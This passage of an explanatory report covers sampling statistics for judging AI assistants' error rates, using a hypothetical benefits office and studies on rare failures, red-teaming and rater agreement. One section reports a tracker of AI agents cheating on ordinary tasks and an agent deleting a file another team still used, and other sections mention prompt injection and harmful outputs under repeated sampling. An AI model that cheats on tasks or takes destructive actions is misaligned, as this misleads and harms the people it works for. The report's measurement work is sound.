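P(accept) = Σ [n! / (d! (n − d)!)] × rᵈ × (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ᵈ, summed over d = 0, 1, …, c

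Each term is the probability of finding exactly d wrong answers. With c = 1, for example, the sum is the probability of no wrong answers, (1 − r)ⁿ, plus the probability of exactly one, n × r × (1 − r)ⁿ⁻¹.

The operating characteristic curve plots this probability against r. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* gives the example of a plan with n = 52 and c = 3, which accepts 98% of batches with a fault rate of 2%, 74% of those at 5% and 22% of those at 10%. If an office tolerated an error rate of 2% and used this plan, it would accept an assistant with an error rate of 5% about three times in four.

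The formula assumes that the batch is much larger than the sample, which is true of 100,000 answers. The size of the batch then hardly matters, so the office would need the same sample size for a million answers a month.

### Two plans for the benefits office

Suppose the office allows no errors in the sample, so c = 0. An assistant with r = 2% passes with probability 0.98ⁿ, and the smallest n that brings this below 5% is 149. If 149 randomly chosen answers are all correct, the office can rule out an error rate of 2% or more at 95% confidence. Checking them takes about 15 hours.

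However, this plan also rejects most good systems. An assistant with r = 1%, half the tolerated rate, passes only about 22% of the time, and one with r = 0.5% passes about 47% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, an assistant could make only about one error in 2,900 answers.

The office can reject fewer good systems by checking more answers and allowing a few errors. Suppose it sets the AQL at 0.5% and both risks at 5%. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard search for the plan. The search starts with c = 0 and finds the smallest sample that controls the consumer's risk. If that plan does not also control the producer's risk, c goes up by one and the search repeats. With c = 4, an assistant with a 0.5% error rate passes only 92% of the time, below the required 95%. The search ends at c = 5 and n =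 523.

| True error rate (r) | Chance of passing: 149 answers, c = 0 | Chance of passing: 523 answers, c = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 86% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 47% | 95% |
| 1% | 22% | 58% |
| 1.5% | 11% | 20% |
| 2% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| 3% | 1.1% | 0.2% |

Both plans protect claimants equally well against an assistant with a 2% error rate. The larger plan takes about 52 hours of checking instead of 15, but a good assistant is far more likely to pass it. An assistant with a 1% error rate still has little better than an even chance of passing. To accept such an assistant 95% of the time, the office would have to check nearly 1,600 answers. Lower limits require even more checking, because halving the limit roughly doubles the sample needed.

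The office allows only five errors in 523, although 2% of 523 is more than ten. If it allowed ten, it would accept an assistant with a true error rate of exactly 2% about 53% of the time. A rule that passes any sample with an error rate up to 2% therefore gives claimants little protection against an assistant slightly over the limit.

An assistant that passes at 95% confidence does not necessarily have a 95% chance of being within the limit, because that chance also depends on what share of the assistants the office tests are poor. Suppose half of the candidates have an error rate of 1% and the other half are just above 2%. With the smaller plan, about 18% of the assistants that passed would be over the limit, because the plan rejects so many of the better ones. With the larger plan, about 8% would be.

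A factory can still use a rejected batch if it checks every item and replaces the bad ones. NIST calculates that for batches of 10,000 under the 52-item plan, if 3% of items are faulty, inspectors check 753 items per batch on average, because they must check every item in a rejected batch. The benefits office cannot do the same, because each answer takes six minutes to check. If the assistant failed, the office would have to repair it, restrict it to easier questions or switch it off, and the office should decide which before it draws the sample.

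### Deciding instead of estimating

Acceptance sampling gives a yes-or-no decision, which can require less checking than estimating r. Klie and colleagues compared the two for annotation, which means labelling text or images to train and test models. Annotation teams commonly check a small sample and report the share of errors without a margin of error. In a batch of 1,000 labels with a true error rate of 5%, a sample of 100 gives a margin of error of about ±4 percentage points at 95% confidence, so a team could not tell a very good batch from a poor one.

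One study found that acceptance sampling could reduce the number of checks by up to about half with similar statistical guarantees. That reduction comes from a sequential plan, in which the inspector checks one item at a time and stops as soon as the errors so far justify a decision. The version that performed best also stops at a maximum sample size. Plans with a single fixed sample reduce the number of checks by less, and sometimes not at all.

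In tests on two existing datasets with known errors, the results depended heavily on the batch. One dataset, IMDB, contained 24,799 texts from film reviews, about 2% of them mislabelled. Under strict limits (AQL 1%, RQL 3%), a confidence interval needed at least 992 checks, a single fixed sample needed 682, and the sequential plan needed 462 on average. Under relaxed limits (AQL 2%, RQL 5%), the fixed sample needed 305 checks, more than the 260 needed for whichever of the two confidence intervals required fewer.

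The other dataset, CoNLL 2003, had errors in 6.4% of its sentences. The strict sequential plan needed 92 checks on average to reach a decision on it, compared with 585 for a single sample, because errors accumulate quickly in a bad batch.

Sequential plans work less well when the true error rate lies near or between the two quality levels. In the relaxed IMDB test, a sequential plan with no maximum sample size needed 620 checks on average, twice as many as the single-sample plan. Klie and colleagues call the range between the two levels the indifference zone. IMDB's 2% error rate fell inside this zone under the strict plan, and the verdict varied across repeated trials.

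A simpler way for the benefits office to check fewer answers would be to stop at the sixth error, when rejection is already certain. For an assistant that is wrong 5% of the time, the sixth error would come after about 120 answers on average. Stopping early to accept is riskier, because a manager who checks answers until the tally looks good, without limits fixed in advance, loses the protection the plan was supposed to give.

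The office would still want to know roughly what r is, if only to see whether the assistant is getting worse, and it can estimate this from the same sample. Five errors in 523 give an observed rate of just under 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3% to 2.2%.

### Checking the discarded pile in legal review

Lawyers use sampling to find out what software has missed. In American litigation, each side must hand over the documents covered by the other's requests. When there are millions of emails, software may discard most of them before a lawyer reads any, and the other side will want to know what was discarded.

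A 2018 order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a price-fixing case in a federal court in Illinois, set out a protocol for checking a document review by sampling. Where software had excluded documents from review, the party that ran the review drew a random sample of 3,000: 500 that its reviewers had marked as responsive, 500 that they had marked as not responsive, and 2,000 that the software had excluded. Someone who knew the subject then marked all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from. The party used the results to estimate recall, the share of all responsive documents that the review had found.

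Some invented figures show why recall is more informative than the error rate in the discarded pile:

| Pile | Documents | Responsive in the sample | Estimated responsive documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked responsive | 40,000 | 475 of 500 | 38,000 |
| Marked not responsive | 60,000 | 25 of 500 | 3,000 |
| Excluded by software | 900,000 | 20 of 2,000 | 9,000 |

Only 1% of the excluded documents are responsive, but that amounts to 9,000 documents. Recall is 38,000 out of 50,000, or 76%, so the review missed nearly a quarter of the responsive documents. This estimate is rough, because 20 responsive documents in a sample of 2,000 are compatible with a true rate between about 0.6% and 1.5%. That uncertainty alone would put recall anywhere from 69% to 82%.

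The order described recall of around 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but did not make it a pass mark. Recall below that range could be acceptable, and recall above it inadequate, depending on how many documents the review had missed and what they contained. This approach allows for judgement about severity, which a fixed acceptance number does not, but it also gives the parties more to dispute.

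A deployer that filters its model's answers should make the same calculation. Suppose the benefits office releases 80,000 answers, of which 800 are wrong, and holds back 20,000, of which 200 are wrong. The released answers have a 1% error rate, which is within the 2% limit, but the filter has missed 800 of the 1,000 errors.

### When the test questions do not match real use

All these calculations assume a random sample of the answers that the office wants to judge. Those answers don't exist before launch, so staff usually write the test questions or take them from old emails and calls. The assistant compared with caseworkers earlier was wrong only 1.45% of the time because just 5% of its questions were complex. If the test used that mix but claimants asked complex questions 20% of the time, the real error rate would be 2.8%. A larger sample with the same mix would estimate the 1.45% more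 precisely but would not bring the estimate closer to 2.8%.

If the office knows the real mix of questions, it can work out an error rate for each type and weight the rates by that mix. This helps only if the test questions of each type resemble what claimants ask. Staff may write clear questions with all the necessary facts, while a claimant may describe three problems at once and leave out the fact that decides the case.

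Once the assistant is running, the office can draw from its logs, but the sample may still be skewed if it includes only conversations that users chose to rate or that took place in office hours. Even a random sample contains few examples of an uncommon topic. If disability questions make up 5% of traffic, a sample of 523 would include about 26 of them. To test a separate 1% limit for that topic with c = 0, the office would need 299 faultless answers to disability questions.

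*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language that requires the tester to state exactly which prompts a result covers. The tester describes the population of prompts as a graph that links related scenarios or questions. A program picks random parts of the graph, turns each into a prompt and records whether the model's response is acceptable. It can then calculate a confidence interval for the model's success rate across the whole population, including prompts it never drew.

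In tests using this method, Qwen-VL, a model that interprets images, gave incorrect and unsafe responses at least 90% of the time in scenes involving a right turn in the rain. A small language model, Qwen-3 (4B), had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information when prompts were designed to extract it. These figures do not show how often either model fails in ordinary use, because the prompts represent particular, difficult conditions.

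The benefits office could use the same approach to combine benefits, household types and ways of phrasing a question. A result below 2% would hold for those combinations in the proportions the office chose. This is still better than an unexplained collection of test questions, because a critic could see, for instance, that the program left out claimants who write in Polish.

Deployers also rely on rates that other organisations measure on their own scenarios. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in one case an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a file that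 another team was still using.

Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios that Gray Swan's researchers wrote. A model could score 0.8% by cheating in 20% of runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. A deployer whose work resembled that scenario would see a rate 25 times the published figure. Some of the estimates are also imprecise. Faisal gives Claude Opus 5.5's rate as 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so a deployer with a 2% limit could not tell whether the model met it, even for these scenarios.

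The tracker can help organisations decide which models to try, since a gap as wide as 0.8% to 18.6% is unlikely to be chance. But the models' ranking can change with the task. Faisal notes that Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads.

### Other ways AI use breaks the assumptions

**Answers in the same conversation often share an error.** An assistant that misunderstands a claimant's household at the start may get every later answer wrong. Klie and colleagues advise sampling whole sentences when the labels within a sentence depend on each other, and counting each sentence as one item. An office that reads whole conversations but counts every answer separately will overstate its evidence. Suppose it reads 105 conversations of five answers each, counts them as 525 answers, and still allows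 five errors. If errors were independent, the plan would accept an assistant with a 2% error rate 5% of the time. In the extreme case where all five answers in a conversation are right or wrong together, it would accept that assistant about 38% of the time.

Drawing single answers at random from the whole month avoids this problem, even if errors cluster, because each answer has the same chance of being picked. But it takes longer, because the caseworker has to read a new conversation to understand each answer.

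**The system changes after the test.** A supplier may update the model, the office may edit its instructions, and benefit rates change every year. A pass before such a change is weak evidence about the system after it. NIST describes acceptance sampling plans as "one-shot deals" and distinguishes them from long-run quality control. The office could stay on one version of the model if the supplier allows it, and test again after any important change.

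If the benefits office tests every month, an assistant whose error rate stayed at 0.5% all year would still have about a 46% chance of failing the 523-answer plan at least once. The office therefore needs a policy that does not automatically end the service after a single failure. Dodge's approach, which NIST quotes, was to inspect more when a feature is important and less when recent quality is good. The office might take a second, larger sample after a failure and withdraw the assistant if that sample failed too.

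**Teams reuse the sample to improve the system.** If a team finds eight wrong answers, edits the assistant's instructions until it answers all eight correctly and runs the same 523 questions again, the new score is weak evidence of how the assistant will do on questions it has not seen. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of models' training data. The office similarly needs to keep the questions it uses to improve the assistant separate from those it uses to decide on release.

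Even drawing a fresh sample for every version does not fully solve the problem. If a team tried five versions that all still had a 2% error rate, at least one would pass the larger plan about 23% of the time. A team expecting five attempts could set the consumer's risk at 1% for each, which would keep the overall risk below 5% but require more checking.

**Inspectors make mistakes.** The formula includes only the errors that caseworkers notice. If caseworkers missed one wrong answer in five and never marked a correct answer as wrong, an assistant with a 2% error rate would appear to have a 1.6% rate, and it would pass the 523-answer plan about 16% of the time.

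## Failures too rare to appear in a test

The unsafe insulin advice in the earlier example may be too rare to appear in a sample of a few hundred answers. If the benefits office checks 500 answers and finds none that are dangerous, it has learned only an upper limit on how often dangerous answers occur.

Let r now be the true rate of dangerous answers. As in the sampling plan that allows no errors, n randomly chosen answers are all safe with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate that a clean sample leaves possible at 95% confidence is the r that solves

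(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When r is small, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, and so

r ≈ 3 / n

If none of 500 test answers is dangerous, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or about 600 dangerous answers a month. Statisticians calculate this limit with the rule of three.

| Rate to rule out | Faultless checks needed | Time at six minutes each |
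|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 30 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 300 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 3,000 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 30,000 hours |

To rule out a rate of one dangerous answer in 100,000, the office would have to check three months of answers and find no dangerous ones. An assistant with half that rate would still produce at least one dangerous answer in 78% of such tests. If the office decided in advance to allow one dangerous answer, it would have to check about 474,000 answers.

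Tests can be larger when a program can mark the answers. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports results for an evaluation size of one million on maths problems generated from templates. Even at that size, the upper limit on the failure rate of a model with no failures is 5.3 in a million. This is higher than the 3 in a million given by the rule of three because the paper uses a stricter interval.

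### A claim of fewer than one in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. According to Healthcare Dive, it also claimed a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, which is the same number.

In September 2024 the state's Attorney General, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with the company. His office alleged that these metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about the products' accuracy and safety (Texas Attorney General, 2024). At least four major Texas hospitals were supplying patient data to the software. The announcement gave no other estimate of the error rate.

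Under the agreement, any company statement that uses a metric must disclose what the metric means and how Pieces calculated it, according to Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024). Pieces can instead hire an independent auditor, according to Fox's *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*. The agreement did not ban such claims or impose a financial penalty. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its hallucination rate accurately. The agreement did not establish the true rate. It lasts five years, although the Attorney General can end it after one.

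To support the claim by testing alone, Pieces would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries from real hospital use and find no severe errors. Reviewers would have to compare each summary with the patient's record, because errors can go unreported. If they caught only 80% of severe errors, the number of summaries needed would rise to about 375,000. Checking that many at ten minutes each would take more than 60,000 hours of clinical work.

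The company would also have to define "severe" before the review and state the unit it used for the error rate. One severe error per 100,000 sentences would be a much weaker claim than one per 100,000 summaries, since a summary contains many sentences. The disclosure terms therefore matter, even though they set no standard of accuracy.

In a press release marking its first million summaries, Pieces Technologies said it was on track for less than one severe error per million. Even if the company had checked all of those summaries and found no severe errors, the upper limit on the severe error rate for future summaries would have been about three in a million.

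A hospital buying the software could challenge the 1-in-100,000 claim more easily than confirm it. If it checked 1,000 summaries and found no severe errors, it could rule out only rates above 0.3%, which is 300 times the advertised figure. But if it found even one, the claim would be seriously doubtful, because a rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce at least one severe error in only about 1% of samples that size.

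### How much evidence a clean test provides

The 95% standard is a convention that doesn't account for how bad a missed failure would be or what the tester knew before the test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives a standard from those two things. The paper is about red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm, but the calculation applies to any test with pass-or-fail results.

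The tester compares two possible models. An unsafe one does harm at rate p, and an acceptable one at half that rate. O is the prior odds that the model is unsafe, so O = 1 means the tester thinks either is equally likely. L is the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. A test of n cases with no harm multiplies the odds by

Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

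Release makes sense if the odds of a failure after the test, O × Λ, are no higher than 1/L. Here O is the odds before the test, Λ is the factor by which the test result changes them, and L is how many times worse a missed failure is than a delay. Λ must therefore be no higher than 1 / (L × O). If a missed failure is 100 times as bad as a delay and the prior odds are even, Λ must be 0.01 or lower.

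| Harm rate of the unsafe model | Zero-failure count, 95% | Zero-failure count, 99% | Kaur's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 92,097 |

Kaur's minimum is about double the 99% count because Kaur assumes that the acceptable model also does harm, at half the unsafe model's rate. The 99% count is based only on how unlikely an unsafe model is to pass. Kaur's calculation compares that with how likely an acceptable model is to pass. Both models are unlikely to produce a long clean run, so each clean case provides only about half as much evidence. If the acceptable model never did harm, the minimum would fall to the 99% count. If it did harm at 90% of the unsafe rate, the minimum for an unsafe rate of 1 in 100 would be about 4,560 cases.

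Under the same assumption, a model with an acceptable harm rate of 1 in 200 would get through 915 cases without a failure only about 1% of the time, so a tester who insisted on a clean result would reject almost every model that deserved to pass. The formula also supports a rule that allows some failures. Each failure roughly doubles the odds that the model is unsafe, and about 138 further clean cases bring the odds back down. As with acceptance numbers, the tester would have to fix the rule in advance.

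The size of the test depends far more on the harm rate than on the costs. Making a missed failure ten times as costly adds 458 cases at a harm rate of 1 in 100, but making the harm ten times rarer requires ten times as many cases. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, such as the one Pieces advertised, the test needs at least 921,028 cases.

Prior odds are easier to abuse. If the benefits office thought the assistant was four times as likely to be acceptable as unsafe, it would need 639 clean cases instead of 915. If it thought the reverse, it would need 1,190. A supplier and a claimants' charity could reasonably start from different odds, so the office should publish the odds it used.

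Kaur finds that existing test sets are large enough to detect common harms but not rare ones. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would get a clean result 59% of the time on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. The largest of the eight sets compared has 2,100 items. Unless the test requests represent real use, a clean result does not establish any upper limit on the rate of harm after release.

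Skilled attackers may provide stronger evidence than a longer list of questions. Suppose a red-team campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign would then cut the odds that the model is unsafe to a ninth of their previous value. The same reduction would take roughly 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. Three independent failed campaigns would meet the 100-to-1 standard. These success rates are illustrative, and a tester would have to measure the rate for unsafe models by running the campaign against a model known to have the fault. Kaur also warns against counting each prompt in a campaign as a separate trial, since an attacker chooses each one in response to the last answer.

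### Asking the same question many times

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a question that gets a safe answer once may get a dangerous one later. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse them. When limited to its single most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had given at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests.

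Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, turned repetition into a stress test. The main comparison used 90 prompts covering 18 kinds of risk. Four models answered each prompt three times, as in an ordinary benchmark, and then 100 times at the same setting. Another model, GPT-4o mini, labelled the answers. Multiplying each failure rate by 100,000 gives the expected number of incidents in that many similar queries:

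| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5,361 | 1,262 |
| Harmful content, or no explicit refusal | 19,504 | 1,715 |
| Either of these, or incoherent text | 19,504 | 7,821 |

Gemma has about four times as many incidents as GPT-OSS under the narrowest definition, eleven times as many under the middle one and two and a half times as many under the broadest. The middle definition is debatable. If a claimant asked the benefits assistant how to hide savings, and it explained the penalties for fraud without explicitly refusing to help, its answer would be a failure under the marking rules, though an office might prefer it to a bare refusal.

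Broadwater's prompts come from a safety benchmark, so the figures do not predict how often harmful answers would occur in ordinary use. If only 100 of the benefits office's 100,000 monthly questions resembled those prompts, Gemma would give about five harmful answers to them a month, rather than the 5,361 expected if all the questions did. Each model's 9,000 answers also came from only 90 prompts. Repeating a prompt measures its failure rate more precisely but cannot reveal a fault that only a different question would trigger.

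Broadwater argues that the repeated test exposed risks hidden by the short one, on which Gemma and GPT-OSS had scored 0.978 and 0.989. Under the same scoring rule, the repeated test's labels give averages of about 0.88 and 0.92. Repetition alone cannot explain the whole drop, because asking the same questions more often at the same setting should make an average steadier without moving it that far. Something else probably differed between the two tests.

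### Forecasting from small tests

Several research groups have tried to estimate how often rare failures occur without running hundreds of thousands of tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that a query can be risky even if the model's first answer to it was safe. They estimate the probability p that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, convert p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and look at the ten highest scores.

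If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, the theory of extreme values suggests that, for the riskiest queries, the logarithm of S falls roughly in a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

The forecaster fits a and b to the ten highest scores and extends the line. To forecast the score of the riskiest query among 100,000, the forecaster sets S to 1/100,000 and solves for ψ. Insurers and engineers use similar reasoning to estimate the height of a flood worse than any on record.

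Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast how risky the worst of 90,000 would be. For dangerous chemical and biological instructions, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method was less accurate at forecasting the chance of at least one bad output across a whole deployment, where a typical forecast from 1,000 queries was wrong by a factor of about 20. For the benefits office, a tenfold error could mean ten dangerous answers a month instead of one.

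The forecasts assume that test queries and real queries come from the same source, and that the ten riskiest test queries are enough to show the shape of the tail. Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts on deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test. Most of the misuse experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quicker to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer.

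Angell and colleagues address that last weakness with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one hundredth of a failure. With 500 samples, the method can estimate rates near 1 in 10,000, and it needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition. But it requires access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), which a deployer that rents a model usually doesn't have.

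Their results also show that an estimate for one wording may reveal little about another. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the model Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of answering harmfully. The riskiest of 25 ordinary rewordings raised that to 19%. The researchers could check their estimates against only 10,000 plain samples per query, so the one-in-a-million figure is much less certain than the 19%.

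In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare events using only a model's answers. They break a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one answer in ten passes a first level of severity, and one in ten of those passes a second, then one in 100 passes both. Each stage starts from prompts that reached the previous level, and the method can produce an estimate from as few as 200 evaluations. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies the same principle to probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

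This method works best for faults that vary in degree. Eshra and colleagues tested it on excessively long and repetitive answers, which a program can measure, but unsafe insulin advice has no equally obvious scale. Their prompts come from a mathematical procedure instead of real users, and they say the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in deployment.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to forecast how often a new model will produce faulty replies. The method removes the old model's last reply from a real past conversation, has the new model write another, and counts the faults. Across about 1.3 million conversations, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report that the largest miss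 for GPT-5.4 was a behaviour forecast at 1.7 per 100,000 replies that occurred at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000. They attribute most of that error to differences between the simulation and the live system.

For GPT-5.4, OpenAI's method did no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would not change, although it did better on most behaviours whose rates changed substantially. The benefits office could use the method on its own logs before switching models, subject to privacy rules, but staff would still have to mark the new answers. A larger set of conversations would not remove the limit on rare events, and OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

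### The older argument against relying on tests

Engineers debated this problem in aircraft software long before language models. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, argued that testing alone could not establish the extremely low failure rates expected of such software. By the rule of three, showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours requires three billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

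Littlewood and Strigini also showed that if a tester starts with no view about the failure rate and sees n cases without a failure, the chance of getting through the next n without one is only about one half. After three months of faultless answers, the benefits office would have a roughly even chance of another three.

Newer methods reduce the number of tests by adding assumptions, such as that a straight-line trend continues beyond the data. Butler and Finelli had objected to a similar shortcut, in which engineers multiplied the failure rates of several programs as if they failed independently. Checking such an assumption at very low failure rates can require as much testing as the shortcut was meant to avoid. The objection is strongest for rates like one in a billion. A forecast for a hundredfold increase in use is easier to defend, because a deployer can check it against the results as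 use grows.

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) applies this engineering tradition to LLMs, for which the sampling assumptions discussed earlier are harder to meet. It also distinguishes tests that look for faults from tests that estimate how often users will encounter them. In an older study of nine IBM software products, about a third of the known faults would each have caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of those faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten in the same period. The number of faults a red team finds is therefore a poor guide to the failure rate.

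The benefits office can reduce the testing it needs by concentrating on the answers most likely to be dangerous. Suppose that 1,000 of its 100,000 monthly answers concern illness or medicines, and that all the dangerous ones are among them. If staff checked 3,000 such answers and found none dangerous, the office could put the dangerous rate at no more than 1 in 1,000 within the group, and so 1 in 100,000 overall. That would take 300 hours instead of 30,000. Staff could also read every such answer before release, which would take 100 hours a month. Both approaches depend on identifying these conversations, and a search for drug names would miss a diabetic claimant who writes only that they are "making the pens last".

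## Human raters as the standard of error

Every method so far relies on counting errors, and an answer is counted as an error only when someone marks it as one. That person is usually a rater, either a member of staff or an outside expert, who judges each answer in a sample. The deployer treats these judgements as ground truth, but their reliability depends on the raters' instructions and training, the number of people who mark each answer and the rule for settling disputes.

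### How a rating exercise produces a verdict

Written guidelines define what counts as an error. The benefits office could call an answer wrong if any statement in it conflicts with current regulations, or only if a claimant who relied on it would lose money or miss a deadline. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which physicians graded 356 of the 7,545 notes that an AI scribe had drafted. They looked for accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations and bias, and scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if left uncorrected. Scores like these would help the benefits office estimate what share of its errors are serious, which it needs to apply the cost rule.

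Raters can then practise on the same examples and discuss their differences. Some projects skip this step. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a study at a Dutch hospital, the raters had written instructions but no joint practice session. Two clinicians independently rated each pair of summaries without knowing which a physician had written. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, also sets a minimum of two independent experts per review.

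When two people mark the same answer, an organisation needs a rule for settling disagreements. In *Performance of large language models as an information resource*, three experts rated medical answers separately and a fourth settled their differences. They could mark an answer as accurate and complete, accurate but incomplete, or inaccurate. GOV.UK Chat's accuracy score did not distinguish accurate but incomplete answers from inaccurate ones.

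*BabelSafe* (2026), a safety test in several languages, used the majority verdict of ten raters and treated a 5–5 split as a tie. *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text* let experts abstain if the content was ambiguous or outside their field, so only 246 of the 250 items received verdicts. The four missing verdicts are 1.6% of the sample, almost as many as the five errors that a 2% limit would allow.

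### Agreement, accuracy and kappa

High agreement between raters, meaning that they often give the same verdict, does not establish that their verdicts are accurate. Two caseworkers who learned the rules from the same outdated leaflet could agree on every answer and be wrong about many of them. Low agreement is more informative, because if two raters give opposite verdicts on a question with one correct answer, one of them must be wrong.

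The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of answers on which raters match, but this can look impressive when faults are rare. Suppose two caseworkers each mark the same 1,000 answers:

| | Second caseworker flags | Second caseworker passes |
|---|---|---|
| **First caseworker flags** | 10 | 40 |
| **First caseworker passes** | 40 | 910 |

Suppose two raters review the same 1,000 answers. Each flags 50, or 5%, and they agree on 920, or 92%. But two people who each flagged 5% of answers at random would agree 90.5% of the time, because they would both flag 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of answers and both pass 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%.

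Cohen's kappa (κ) adjusts for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here κ = (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.015 / 0.095, or about 0.16. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. On one common scale, anything up to 0.20 counts as "slight" agreement, although the scale's boundaries are a matter of opinion.

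Kappa also depends on how common the faults are. If each caseworker had flagged half of the answers and they had still agreed on 92%, kappa would be 0.84. An office should therefore publish the four counts as well as kappa. In this example, the caseworkers flagged 90 answers between them, but both flagged only 10 of those.

The error rate then depends on what the office does with the 80 disputed answers:

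| Dispute rule | Answers counted as wrong | Error rate | Within the 2% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both caseworkers must flag the answer | 10 | 1% | Yes |
| A third person decides, and upholds one flag in ten | 18 | 1.8% | Yes |
| A third person decides, and upholds half the flags | 50 | 5% | No |
| Either caseworker may flag the answer | 90 | 9% | No |

If a third person settles the 80 disputed flags, the office meets its limit only when that person upholds ten or fewer. The rule also affects acceptance sampling. Under the 523-answer plan, this assistant would pass about 58% of the time if both caseworkers had to flag an answer for it to count as an error, and almost never if one flag were enough. The office should choose the rule before it sees the results, for the same reason it fixes the acceptance number in advance.

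### Clinicians marking replies to people in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI reported on changes to how ChatGPT replies to people who show signs of mental distress. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies from different models. Separately, automated graders checked whether replies complied with OpenAI's written guidelines, using more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each topic:

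| Topic | Compliance, August version of GPT-5 | Compliance, October version | Fall in undesired replies from GPT-4o, judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 97% | 42% |

The compliance rates come from grading by language models, not by the clinicians. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes this method and explains that error rates on these deliberately hard cases do not represent ordinary use. The announcement gives only relative improvements for the clinicians' verdicts. A 52% fall in undesired replies could be from 40% to about 19%, or from 4% to about 2%, so a deployer could not compare it with a maximum acceptable error rate.

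Clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71–77% of the time. OpenAI also reported "over 95% reliability" in long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. A target of 95% is hard to interpret when experts agree less often than that.

If the target refers to the average clinician's verdict, it cannot be met on those replies. When two clinicians disagree on 23% of replies, one of them objects to each disputed reply, so their average objection rate is at least 11.5% and their average pass rate is at most 88.5%. At 71% agreement, the maximum average pass rate is 85.5%. For raters to pass 95% of replies on average, they must agree on at least 90% of them. The benefits office's limit of 2% would require at least 96% agreement if it applied to the average caseworker's verdict.

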